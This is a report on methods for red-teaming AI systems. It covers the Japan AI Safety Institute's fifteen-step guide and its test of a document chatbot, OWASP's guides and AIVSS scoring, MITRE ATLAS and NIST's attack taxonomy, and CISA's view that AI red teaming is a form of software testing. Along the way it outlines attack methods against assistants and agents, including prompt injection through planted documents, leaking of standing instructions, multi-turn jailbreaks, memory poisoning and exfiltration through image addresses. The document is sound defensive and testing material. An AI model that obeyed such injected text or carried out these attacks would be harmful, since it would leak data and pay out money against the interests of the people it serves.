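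| 2. Secure resources | System manager | Budget, staff, tools and, if necessary, a contract with an outside firm |
| 3. Plan | Red team | A plan with the scope, type of test and schedule |
| 4. Prepare the environment | Red team and system manager | Test accounts, access to logs, advance notice to affected departments |
| 5. Confirm the escalation flow | Red team, in agreement with the system manager and others | A procedure for emergencies |

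The red team includes attack planners, who devise and carry out the attacks, and experts on the system and its field of use. An attack planner must be independent of the system manager, who has a release date to meet. This independence is limited, because the planner can work for the same company, and the system manager sets the budget and writes the final report. The institute suggests an outside firm mainly for companies that lack enough skilled people, whereas MITRE wants independent parties to test high-risk systems by default.

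In step 3, the planners study diagrams of the system and find out which parts the company built and which it rents. If the model belongs to a supplier, they can usually test it only from the outside, by sending it prompts. They also decide whether to test the live system or a copy. Tests on the live system are more realistic, but they can slow it down, and a system that learns from its users may also learn from the attacks.

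In step 4, the red team can ask colleagues to switch off some monitoring or ignore alerts so that the test does not flood them with false alarms. This makes it harder to complete the results report, which the guide says should state whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks. To find out, a company has to leave at least some of its monitoring on.

The escalation flow in step 5 sets out whom to call if the test breaks something, when to stop, and how to restore the system. It also covers what to do if a real attack occurs during the test. Testers report urgent vulnerabilities immediately instead of waiting for the final report. Security testers would put most of this in their rules of engagement.

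### Risk scenarios and attack scenarios

The second process covers the attacks themselves.

| Step | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Develop risk scenarios | Attack planners, with experts, the system manager and the IT, security and risk departments | A list of risk scenarios, each with a rating |
| 7. Develop attack scenarios | Attack planners | A list of attack scenarios |
| 8. Conduct the attacks | Attack planners | Attack inputs, written procedures and results |
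| 9. Keep records | Red team | Logs, and screenshots of successful attacks |
| 10. Clean up | Attack planners notify the other departments | Closed test accounts and restored defences |

A risk scenario describes where in the system something could go wrong and what harm would follow, such as an employee reading a colleague's personal data through a chatbot. An attack scenario describes how an attacker could make this happen, specifying the environment, access point and combination of techniques. One risk scenario can lead to several attack scenarios.

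Risk scenarios and attack scenarios call for different knowledge. A personnel manager can explain why a leak of salary data would be serious without knowing anything about prompt injection. The risk remains when an attack stops working, so the team can keep the risk scenario and write a new attack scenario for it. If the team decides not to run an attack for legal or ethical reasons, the Japan AI Safety Institute still wants any high risk recorded in the report.

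Domain experts contribute mostly to the risk scenarios. For a medical chatbot, the experts might be doctors, pharmacists or health lawyers. They can recognise dangerous advice that a security tester would mistake for a normal answer. The institute also recommends inventing typical users and imagining what each might type and how a bad answer could hurt them.

Risk scenarios must cover seven subjects: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. This view of red teaming is broader than MITRE's and includes users who come across harmful information by accident.

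To turn a risk scenario into attack scenarios, the planners ask how an attack could get past each layer of defence. Can a malicious input pass the input filters, or enter through a document that the model reads? Can it make the model produce a harmful output? Would that output pass the output filters, and what damage would it then do?

### From single prompts to the whole system

Step 8 has three stages:

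1. The testers send the model a large number of known attack prompts, usually with an automated tool, to find out which kinds of attack work on it. These prompts don't depend on the attack scenarios.
2. They write a tailored procedure for each attack scenario. They start from the output that would do damage in this particular system and work backwards to the input that might produce it. A procedure can also include other actions, such as planting a document.
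3. They run the procedures against the whole system and check whether the damage really occurs.

The first stage saves work because many attack scenarios need the same opening move, such as getting the model to ignore its standing instructions. Like vulnerability scanners, the automated tools give many false alarms that a person has to check. The later stages are necessary because a harmful output does not always cause harm. For example, if a model writes a command to delete files, the files are at risk only if other software runs it.

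The prepared inputs are "only a starting point" for the third stage. Testers adjust them in response to the system's replies and add new inputs. This is exploratory testing, but the team has written procedures before it begins, so it would find Part 2 of 29119 easier to follow than a team that improvises from the start.

### Reporting and improvement

After the attacks, most of the work passes from the red team to the system manager.

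| Step | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Analyse the results | Attack planners, with the system manager and the IT and security departments | The conditions each vulnerability depends on, and the likely damage |
| 12. Write the results report | Attack planners, while the system manager and others check the facts | A report on the attacks, the evidence and possible repairs |
| 13. Write the final report | System manager | An assessment of the risk to the business |
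| 14. Plan and make improvements | System manager, with the IT, security and risk departments, and executives approve the plan | An improvement plan |
| 15. Follow up | System manager | Progress reports, checks of the repairs and, if necessary, a new test |

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex to the guide, explains that the results report is for establishing what happened and the final report is for considering what it means for the business. Having two reports lets the attack planners record a finding before anyone argues about its business impact. But it also lets the system manager play down a finding in the final report, which is the one executives read, so executives would benefit from asking for both.

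The institute expects a first test before release and further tests afterwards, both periodically and when something changes. The events that can call for a new test include:

- a new threat or an unexpected problem;
- a change in the outside world that makes the model's data out of date;
- new or modified security measures;
- further training of the model;
- a change to the system's standing instructions.

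A company that rents its model may not know when the supplier has retrained it, so its contract would need to require the supplier to disclose retraining.

### The institute's test of a document chatbot

Version 1.10 comes with sample documents from a test of an internal chatbot that employees use for security work. Like the bank's chatbot with document search, it answers from the company's internal documents. The assets to protect are company know-how and personal information.

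The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), the final report on this test, lists 17 people by letter and includes a four-month schedule. It also sets a required level for each safety subject. The level is high for control of harmful output, although the chatbot should still explain hacking methods because its users need them for their work. The level is low for fairness because customers don't see the answers directly. Both decisions depend on how the company uses the chatbot, so generic test prompts could easily fail to reflect them.

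The team wrote seven risk scenarios and three attack scenarios for each, one per layer of defence. One of the seven can be followed from the diagram to the repair:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of the system diagram | The database of internal documents |
| Risk scenario | An administrator uploads a document that users should not see, and they read it through the chatbot |
| Attack scenario | Use the model's access to the database to extract the document's contents |
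| Result | Two attack procedures succeeded |
| Vulnerability | The system does not filter out confidential documents |
| Proposed repair | Check uploads for confidentiality markings, and restrict access by level of confidentiality |

The testers began with about 10,000 automated prompts aimed at the model alone. They then ran 61 of the 70 procedures they had prepared for the whole system. They dropped the risk scenario about mismatched access rights because the test environment did not manage access rights. This omission is significant because better access control is one of the proposed repairs, and nobody has tested it yet.

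Four of the 61 prepared procedures succeeded. The testers also ran 12 modified procedures, one of which succeeded, and 27 new ones, which produced one success and one possible success. These seven results reflected three vulnerabilities: prompt injection, poor filtering of confidential documents, and a possible leak of the chatbot's standing instructions. Only a new procedure revealed the possible leak, so a team that ran only the prepared procedures would have missed it.

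These figures do not amount to an attack success rate of 7%, because the 100 procedures were all different and the final report does not give the number of attempts for each. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that the testers did not always prove that an attack worked, and it does not claim that the scenarios were numerous or detailed enough. The testers also did not check whether the chatbot's ordinary answers were true, although the team had set a high required level for preventing misinformation.

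The team planted a confidential document and a poisoned one in the database to help the attacks succeed. The filtering result therefore shows what happens after an administrator makes a mistake, but not how often administrators make one. A note in the final report says that a real results report need not mention these planted conditions. That makes sense if the real test has no planted conditions, but if it has any, the report should disclose them, as testers in the EU's financial sector must disclose every leg-up.

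### How the ratings changed

The team rated each risk by adding two scores from 1 to 3, one for how feasible the attack is and one for its impact. A total of 5 or 6 is high, and the company should repair the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium, and the company can wait until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 is low and requires no action for now.

In the planning documents, the Japan AI Safety Institute rates the risk of a wrongly uploaded document as high for both feasibility and impact, for a total score of 6. After two attacks based on this scenario succeeded, the final report rates the filtering vulnerability as medium on both, for a total of 4, without explaining the change. It concludes that no urgent repairs are necessary. There may be a good reason for the lower scores, such as the chatbot's small number of users, but a reader would expect successful attacks to raise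 a feasibility score or leave it unchanged.

The prompt injection vulnerability also scored 4, based on high impact and low feasibility. On the team's scale, low feasibility means that an attacker needs something such as advanced expertise or special access. The testers were experts, but their successful attacks consisted of text that any employee could have typed. A medium feasibility score would have raised the total to 5 and made the repair urgent. A company that uses this scale should record the reason for each score, because a single point can determine whether it repairs a flaw now or years later.

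### Using the guide today

A company can use the guide now, whereas the ISO drafts have no published text. It can assign each step to a named person and adapt the sample documents, although these are only in Japanese. A buyer can ask a supplier for specific outputs, such as the list of risk scenarios and the results report. However, the institute lets organisations change the steps, so a contract that only requires a supplier to "follow the guide" would be hard to enforce. The contract should specify the version, the steps and the documents.

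The guide has a separate catalogue of attacks, which the institute can revise without rewriting the method. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *「AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響」に関する更新* announces a second edition of this catalogue, based on recent conference papers. In September 2025, the institute also released an open-source evaluation tool that can help with the first stage of step 8, but it warns that automated tools cannot assess a whole system without manual work.

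The guide has no pass criteria. The rating scale comes closest, but it is only an example, and none of the fifteen steps requires a company to delay a release because of a high rating. The institute also tells teams to define what counts as a successful attack and to set the number of attempts accordingly. It does not suggest a number or a way to calculate one, so two companies' results may not be comparable. The same is true of the proposal for Part 8 of the ISO series.

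The guide's largest gap is its treatment of agents. Version 1.10 discusses them mainly as tools that testers can use to generate attacks. It also covers some dangers of agents as targets, such as plug-ins with too many privileges and software that runs commands written by a model. But it has no method for testing a long series of actions in which each step may look harmless, and the chatbot in its example passes nothing to other software. In its 2026 status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute lists agents among the new factors it has to consider.

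## OWASP's red-teaming guides and the attack catalogues behind them

OWASP, the volunteer organisation behind the *Web Security Testing Guide*, has three documents on testing AI. They overlap with the Japanese guide but pay more attention to agents:

- OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from January 2025, explains which parts of an AI product to examine and how to set up a red team.
- The *AI Testing Guide*, from November 2025, is a collection of individual tests.
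- The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, from mid-2026, takes testers through a complete engagement in eight phases.

OWASP calls the January 2025 guide a "high-level, introductory primer" and promised more practical documents. The manual is one of these. In 29119 terms, the manual sets out a test process, and the *AI Testing Guide* is a source of test cases.

The *AI Testing Guide* has tests for four layers of a product: application, model, data and infrastructure (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*). As in the web guide, each test has an identifier that testers can cite in a report. AITG-MOD-04, for example, covers membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. AITG-MOD-06 covers robustness to new data, which matters even if nobody attacks the system. OWASP still classes the guide as an "incubator" project, so a report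 should state which version the testers used.

### Four levels of evaluation

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* divides the work into four levels. The examples in the table come from the online shop's refund assistant.

| Level | What testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model alone: its origin, its biases, and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) | Does the model give in to false claims of authority? |
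| Implementation | Guardrails such as standing instructions and filters, and the documents the model retrieves | Can text in a delivery note override the shop's instructions? |
| System | The other software, its connections and its suppliers | Does the refund function check who placed the order? |
| Runtime | People, business processes and other agents that interact with the system in use | Do employees approve refunds without reading them because they trust the assistant? |

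Part 7 of the ISO series leaves it unclear whether a red team should attack the model or the whole product. OWASP recommends attacking both and carrying findings from one level to the next. For example, if the model gives in to false claims when tested alone, testers check whether the complete assistant does too. Some flaws appear only in the complete product. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited weak search permissions and needed no flaw in the model.

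Testers do not have to work through the levels in order. A company that acquires a model can check its origin and scan it for malicious code immediately, then attack the running service months later. The guide lists eleven activities for an evaluation, from setting the scope to reporting on a retest. Unlike Part 2 of 29119, the list includes decisions about repairs. It also includes a step for correcting the report after testers discuss it with the people responsible for the system.

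OWASP's idea of red teaming is broad and includes bias and false answers. In one engagement, testers asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot in English about legal blood alcohol limits, and it answered according to the law of English-speaking countries. This could mislead a driver in Japan, but no attacker was involved. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate collection of guidance, takes a narrower view. Its *AI security testing* distinguishes AI security testing from both conventional security testing and validation of a model's performance. A contract that only requires red teaming "according to OWASP" therefore doesn't specify whether testers should look for wrong answers.

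Each level has a long checklist, but many entries are only headings. The entry "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", for example, has no precondition, input or expected result, and no tester could mark it complete. OWASP acknowledges that these are lists of techniques, not full methods. A team can use them to avoid missing a subject, but it has to write the tests itself or take them from elsewhere.

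### The manual's eight phases beside a penetration test

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists the manual as version 1.0. It was still open for public comment on 1 July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it and has described each phase. Most of the phases have a counterpart in NIST's SP 800-115 or in PTES:

| Phase of the manual | Inherited from penetration testing | New for AI |
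|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Objectives and rules of engagement | A wider mix of skills in the team |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Finding out what software the target runs | Inferring the type of model from the way it refuses requests |
| 3. Surface mapping | Listing points of entry and boundaries of trust | Mapping guardrails and the data the model reads |
| 4. Exploitation | Attacking the weaknesses found | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data, copying a model through its answers |
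| 5. Persistence and escalation | Keeping access and gaining further rights | Corrupting an agent's memory or tools so that an attack outlasts the conversation |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Showing what an attacker could reach | Tracing how far a manipulated agent's actions spread |
| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Writing up findings for managers and engineers | Success rates and other statistics |
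| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Repair and retest | Adding successful attacks to the tests that run automatically when the software changes |

The order of work comes almost entirely from penetration testing. The techniques in the fourth phase are the most visibly new part, but the seventh phase changes the method more. A penetration tester who opens another customer's bank statement has proved the flaw and can stop, whereas a red-teamer who talks an assistant into a refund still needs to find out how often this works. The manual therefore includes pass@k, usually defined as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The 88% chance of getting a refund within five attempts, from the shop's test, is a pass@5 figure.

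The fifth phase deals with attacks that persist in an agent's memory, a problem that SP 800-115 could not have anticipated. An intruder on an ordinary server might stay by installing a program, which a scanner can look for. An agent with a long-term memory may instead keep a planted sentence such as "this customer is exempt from the 30-day rule", which looks like any other note. If the shop's assistant had such a memory, testers would have to inspect and reset it after each attempt, as well as clear the conversation.

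NeuralTrust also says that the appendix features its own attack, Echo Chamber. The tester gets a model to refer back to its earlier answers over many turns until its safeguards weaken. Companies that find attacks have knowledge that a volunteer project needs, but they gain publicity when a standard method includes their work.

### Guides for agents and for buyers

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group that promotes secure cloud computing, published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which covers only agents. The guide has 12 categories of threat and includes targets such as an agent's memory and the logic that coordinates its steps, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025). OWASP's January 2025 guide already listed 12 tasks for agents, including hijacking an agent's control, which is also one of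 the Alliance's categories. The summary page *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)* describes four phases in the Alliance's method: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Testers examine the whole chain of actions, for which the Japanese guide has no method. They need another document to decide which threats matter, because the Alliance covers threat modelling separately in its MAESTRO framework, according to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*.

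OWASP has published criteria that companies can use to judge outside red-teaming firms and automated tools. Many buyers cannot tell whether a firm can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. OWASP lists signs of good and bad vendors, with separate criteria for simple systems, such as chatbots with document search, and for advanced ones that use tools. The shop should use the advanced criteria because its assistant can issue refunds. Security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI sponsor the OWASP project (OWASP, 2026), so a buyer should also ask for a sample report and have someone independent read it.

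### Attack catalogues: MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2

OWASP's manual refers testers to MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both catalogues list *tactics*, an attacker's goals at each stage, and *techniques*, ways of achieving them. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* reports that the May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

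Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder often has to get through an ordinary network to reach a model. The other two are specific to AI. *AI Model Access* covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending it questions to holding its weights. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise that involved both. Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The testers sent it enough queries to build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly. When they sent those inputs to the original, it approved resources it should have refused. They never touched the model's code, so a check of the code would not have revealed the attack.

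NIST AI 100-2 (2025), whose title is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy with common definitions, whereas ATLAS follows the stages of an attack. NIST separates predictive AI, such as the bank's loan model, from generative AI, such as its chatbot. For predictive systems, the main classes are:

- evasion, which includes attacks with adversarial examples;
- poisoning of the training data or of the model itself;
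- privacy attacks, which reveal information about the training data or the model.

For generative systems, NIST adds direct attacks through prompts and indirect prompt injection through documents and other outside sources. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by when in the model's lifecycle they happen.

A team testing the refund assistant could use the two catalogues together. It would first use NIST's categories to record that a customer can type messages and add delivery notes, but cannot see the weights or change the training data. The team would therefore prioritize direct and indirect prompt attacks and leave poisoning to the model's supplier. It would then look up prompt injection in ATLAS, read case studies of similar products, and turn the relevant techniques into attack scenarios. It could also use the ATLAS identifiers to compare its findings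 with those of other teams.

ATLAS also has a maturity filter that can help a team choose tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) recommends using it to separate emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with two days might leave such techniques for later, although this would be risky for a system that well-funded attackers want to break.

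The other aid is analysis of real attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Chokepoints are worth testing early because a defence there could stop several attacks.

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) is much shorter than either catalogue and ranks risks by importance. For this edition, OWASP checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents and linked the risks to ATLAS. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, is now third. The incident data make the ranking less dependent on opinion, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

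### Why a catalogue does not measure coverage

Coverage under 29119 requires a list of items. If a team uses the techniques in ATLAS as that list, its coverage figure needs a release number, because MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and the list keeps growing. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE, and 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. A team that had tried 60 of the 66 techniques in September could have reported 91% coverage. Measured against the 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, the same tests would cover only 59%, assuming that MITRE kept all the old entries.

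Each entry also covers an unlimited number of attacks. A tester who types one well-known jailbreak and a tester who spends a week on the same technique in four languages could both mark the entry as tested. Boundary value analysis does not have this problem, because the tester of the refund limit could list exactly three amounts and try each one.

The choice of tools also limits what a red team can find. CSET compares this to a red team testing a bank's physical security. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they look suspicious if the team also wants to find out whether employees will let a stranger in. Similarly, a tool that sends only single prompts cannot find an attack that needs ten turns of conversation. OWASP warns that a model can pass most of a tool's tests and still be insecure, or fail tests designed for a different kind of model without being insecure.

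A list of techniques is still useful in a report if it shows what the testers left out, because a buyer learns more from a statement like "We did not test images or long-term memory" than from a percentage.

### Scoring severity

CVSS, the scoring system that the bank's testers used for the leaked statement, is poorly suited to flaws in models. Its base score measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison reveals no company secret, alters no data and keeps running, so the harm could easily score zero. A flaw in a model can also be hard to score without knowing what the product does with the output, because the same vulnerable model could write poems in one product and transfer money in another.

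For findings of any kind, OWASP suggests four levels in its red-teaming guide, from "low" for minor issues to "critical" for immediate dangers to safety or security. These levels can include the poison recipe, but they depend heavily on judgement. For agents, OWASP is developing a numerical score, AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts from the CVSS 4.0 score of the underlying flaw and adds points for what the agent can do:

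uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Assessors give each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the refund assistant's weakness for false claims has a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.3, which is medium. The factors might look like this:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Issues real refunds without human approval |
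| Tools | 0.5 | Can read orders and issue refunds, but nothing else |
| Natural language | 1 | A customer's words lead directly to refunds |
| Context | 0.5 | Uses only the order and the conversation |
| Non-determinism | 1 | Refuses and grants the same request |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not its reasons |
| Memory | 0.5 | Remembers only the current conversation |
| Changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 each | The assistant has none of these |

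The sum is 5. The threat multiplier is 0.97, OWASP's default, which applies when a working attack exists but criminals are not known to use it. The mitigation factor is 1, because the shop has no effective defence yet:

uplift = (10 − 5.3) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.28

AIVSS = (5.3 + 2.28) × 1 = 7.58, or 7.6 after rounding

The finding moves from medium to high, which seems right for a flaw that lets any customer take money. But the result depends strongly on the mitigation factor. If employees approve every refund, autonomy drops to 0 and the score falls to 7.1, which is still high. If the shop also shows that this approval works reliably, it can use a mitigation factor of 0.67, which counts the same safeguard a second time and lowers the score to 4.8. With that factor, even the worst possible flaw scores only 6.7, so a company that overrates its defences can never have a high or critical finding.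 OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and wants to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

AIVSS also has no input for a measured success rate. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts and one that works 35 times could get the same score, so a red-team report should give the rate separately. OWASP advises comparing severity bands rather than decimal scores, and never averaging the scores, because the steps on the scale are not equal. This is sensible advice, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ratings whose steps are also unequal.

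### Repairing a flaw in a model

A programmer fixed the shop's original refund limit by changing one comparison in the code. There is no equivalent fix for a model that treats false claims about staff promises as true, because this tendency comes from the combined effect of a vast number of weights that also shape its replies on other subjects. Engineers therefore usually have to add a filter, retrain the model or restrict what it is allowed to do.

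In one OWASP example, an attacker gets a chatbot to reply with an image whose web address contains private data. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. OWASP recommends controlling the model's output and having the surrounding software clean up web addresses. Cleaning up addresses is more dependable because it works on any address, however the attacker worded the prompt. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases in the model's input or output is easier to evade and may block honest customers.

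Retraining can weaken the tendency itself, but it takes longer, and a company that rents its model may have to wait for the supplier. As with the loan model, retraining can also make something else worse. For example, the assistant may start rejecting claims from customers who really did receive a promise.

Reducing an agent's permissions limits the damage without changing the model. OWASP's AIVSS document gives the example of a minor technical flaw whose CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 because of the agent around it. Patching the flaw would not lower the risk much, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act without approval. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, similarly recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. The shop did this when it moved the 30-day rule into ordinary code. Reducing permissions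 helps less against harmful text, because a chatbot needs no tools to give dangerous medical advice.

After any of these repairs, the team has to keep checking that the attack no longer works. According to NeuralTrust, testers in the manual's last phase add each successful attack to the automated regression tests and give the defenders a way to detect it. A test that only repeats the attack's exact wording is weak. If the shop blocks the phrase "an employee promised", the test will pass, but a customer who writes "your colleague agreed" may still get the refund. OWASP recommends varying the prompts slightly and repeating each one. The regression tests should also include honest requests, such as a refund 20 days after delivery, to catch an assistant that has started to refuse everyone.

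## CISA's argument that AI red teaming is a kind of software testing

Testers of the shop's refund assistant need success rates, repeated attempts and permission limits, which testers of the original refund function did not need. Officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still regard AI red teaming as ordinary software testing with new tools. Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa made this case in a November 2024 blog post, *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*.

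Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming is one part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI, which is itself part of TEVV for software because an AI system is a kind of software. They accept that tools and technical details differ, but not that AI needs "a drastically different approach". If they are right, a company can extend its existing test teams and procedures to AI instead of building separate ones, and researchers can concentrate on better tools.

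Anyone who disagrees has to name something about AI that older software lacks. Spring and Bawa take three common suggestions and find each of them in ordinary software:

- **Safety risks.** In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine for cancer patients, led to several deaths.
- **The need to test validity and reliability.** Automatic braking software has to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.
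- **Unpredictable behaviour.** Some ordinary faults appear only now and then, and a tiny change in input can have enormous effects.

A footnote connects the argument to 29119 through NIST's SP 800-160, a guide to engineering secure systems. The guide takes its definitions of verification and validation from the ISO 9000 standards on quality management, and its definition of testing from Part 2 of 29119. The connection is weak, because a federal agency could accept Spring and Bawa's whole argument and use the borrowed definition without following the eight processes or anything else in Part 2.

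### Safety risks

The fault in the Therac-25 was a race condition, where the result depends on the order in which operations run. The online shop could have one too. Suppose its refund function checks that an order has had no refund, pays the customer and then records the payment. If a customer presses the button twice quickly, both requests may pass the check before the function records either payment, and the customer gets the money twice. This might happen only once in a thousand attempts, so a programmer might never see it. Testers of ordinary software have therefore long had to deal with faults that are dangerous and hard to reproduce.

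Microsoft's experience supports CISA's argument with regard to security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) covers more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. In one, the team scanned the services of a generative AI application that processed videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests to machines inside the network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A conventional penetration tester could have found and retested this flaw without knowing anything about AI, and a team that attacked only the model would have missed it.

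Another operation fits CISA's argument less well. The testers wanted to know whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes, so they wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. There was no attacker, and any flaw would be in the proportions of men and women, since a single picture of a female secretary isn't wrong. Everyone agrees that a lethal dose of radiation is a failure, but somebody has to decide what proportions the generator should produce, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in real offices, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give a target.

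A stereotyped picture from the image generator is also not a failure of safety or security under the definitions that Spring and Bawa use. They describe AI red teaming as an evaluation of both, and they cite NIST, which defines safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts. The Therac-25 shows that software testers have experience with physical harm, but that experience is weak evidence of whether their methods suit social harm.

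Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful AI replies differ considerably from traditional security flaws. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, testers may not know how often it will do so, why it worked or whether everyone would call the reply harmful. Traditional security flaws, they write, are "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". CISA could answer the first two points by citing race conditions, which are hard to reproduce and trace to a line of code, but it has no equally good answer to disagreement about what counts as harm.

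### Validity and reliability

To test braking software, engineers model how the car moves, estimate how likely various events are and allow a safety margin. They then check that the real system behaves as the design assumes. Spring and Bawa are right that this is testing against unexpected situations and is necessary with or without AI.

But the engineers can easily tell whether the car stopped in time, whereas someone testing a chatbot often has no such test oracle, even when the chatbot's rules are simple. In ARIA, a pilot programme that CISA cites as an example of TEVV for AI, NIST (2025) tested three kinds of application. One had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to plan meals around a user's diet, and the third had to give accurate travel advice. Annotators read the conversations and judged whether the application had broken its rules. Before calibration,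 they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15% of answers).

When testers have no oracle, they can partly make up for it by writing their own. Microsoft's red team has studied how chatbots respond to users in distress, including people who have lost a relative or talk about harming themselves. Because no specification defines the right reply, the team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and rank the possible harm by severity. This is the sort of adaptation CISA has in mind. The work is slow, and the guidelines were unfinished when Bullwinkel and colleagues described them.

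Test levels are another difficulty. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future standard, lists unit and integration testing among the methods that are often difficult to apply to AI or need adapting. A model's unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how the model will affect the software around it. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 has already adapted the usual levels by adding tests of data and models, which suggests that the older method needs changes rather than a replacement.

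### Unpredictable behaviour and Rice's theorem

Spring and Bawa call all software "fundamentally probabilistic", but their examples concern three different things: sensitivity to small changes, chance, and the limits of proof.

CISA's example of sensitivity is a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server. Changing a few bytes of the data it received could give an attacker complete control of the machine. Similarly, a chatbot may refuse a request and then grant it after a slight change of wording. However, the NGINX flaw did not depend on chance, and programmers could remove it by correcting the code.

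Race conditions and cryptography both involve chance. Cryptography uses random numbers on purpose, but only at clearly defined points, so a tester can substitute known numbers and check the rest of the calculation exactly. A language model may use chance in choosing every word of a reply, so testers have to repeat their attempts.

For the limits of proof, Spring and Bawa turn to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from 1953. It covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no general procedure can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether it has the property. The refund function can illustrate the proof:

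1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever issues a refund of more than 100 dollars.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P with its outputs switched off, then issues a refund of 101 dollars.
3. The new program issues the refund only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist.

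The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a programmer can prove that the shop's refund function never approves 100.01 dollars, because the code contains a single comparison. The theorem also applies to programs that do the same thing every time, so it does not support the claim that software is probabilistic.

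It also isn't the reason why a trained model is hard to test. A typical language model has fixed weights, a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length of input. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a tester could try them all. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of prompts of exactly ten tokens is:

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

At a trillion prompts a second, trying each of them once would take about 10³⁵ seconds, more than 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. The obstacle is the number of inputs, which Rice's theorem does not address. (Ordinary computers have finite memory too, so strictly speaking the theorem describes idealised programs. An agent that writes and runs its own software comes closer to these than a model that only answers questions.)

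The theorem supports the more modest claim that no automatic checker will ever make testing unnecessary, whether or not the software uses AI. In practice, ordinary programs are still easier to verify, because programmers can divide them into small functions and prove that the most important ones are correct. Formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable", according to NIST.

A different theoretical result supports CISA's view better than Rice's theorem does. According to research that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, if a language model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Red teaming and repairs can make that prompt harder to find but cannot guarantee that it doesn't exist. Security specialists have long been in the same position, as they try to make an attack cost more than it is worth rather than make it impossible.

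### Whether red teaming counts as testing

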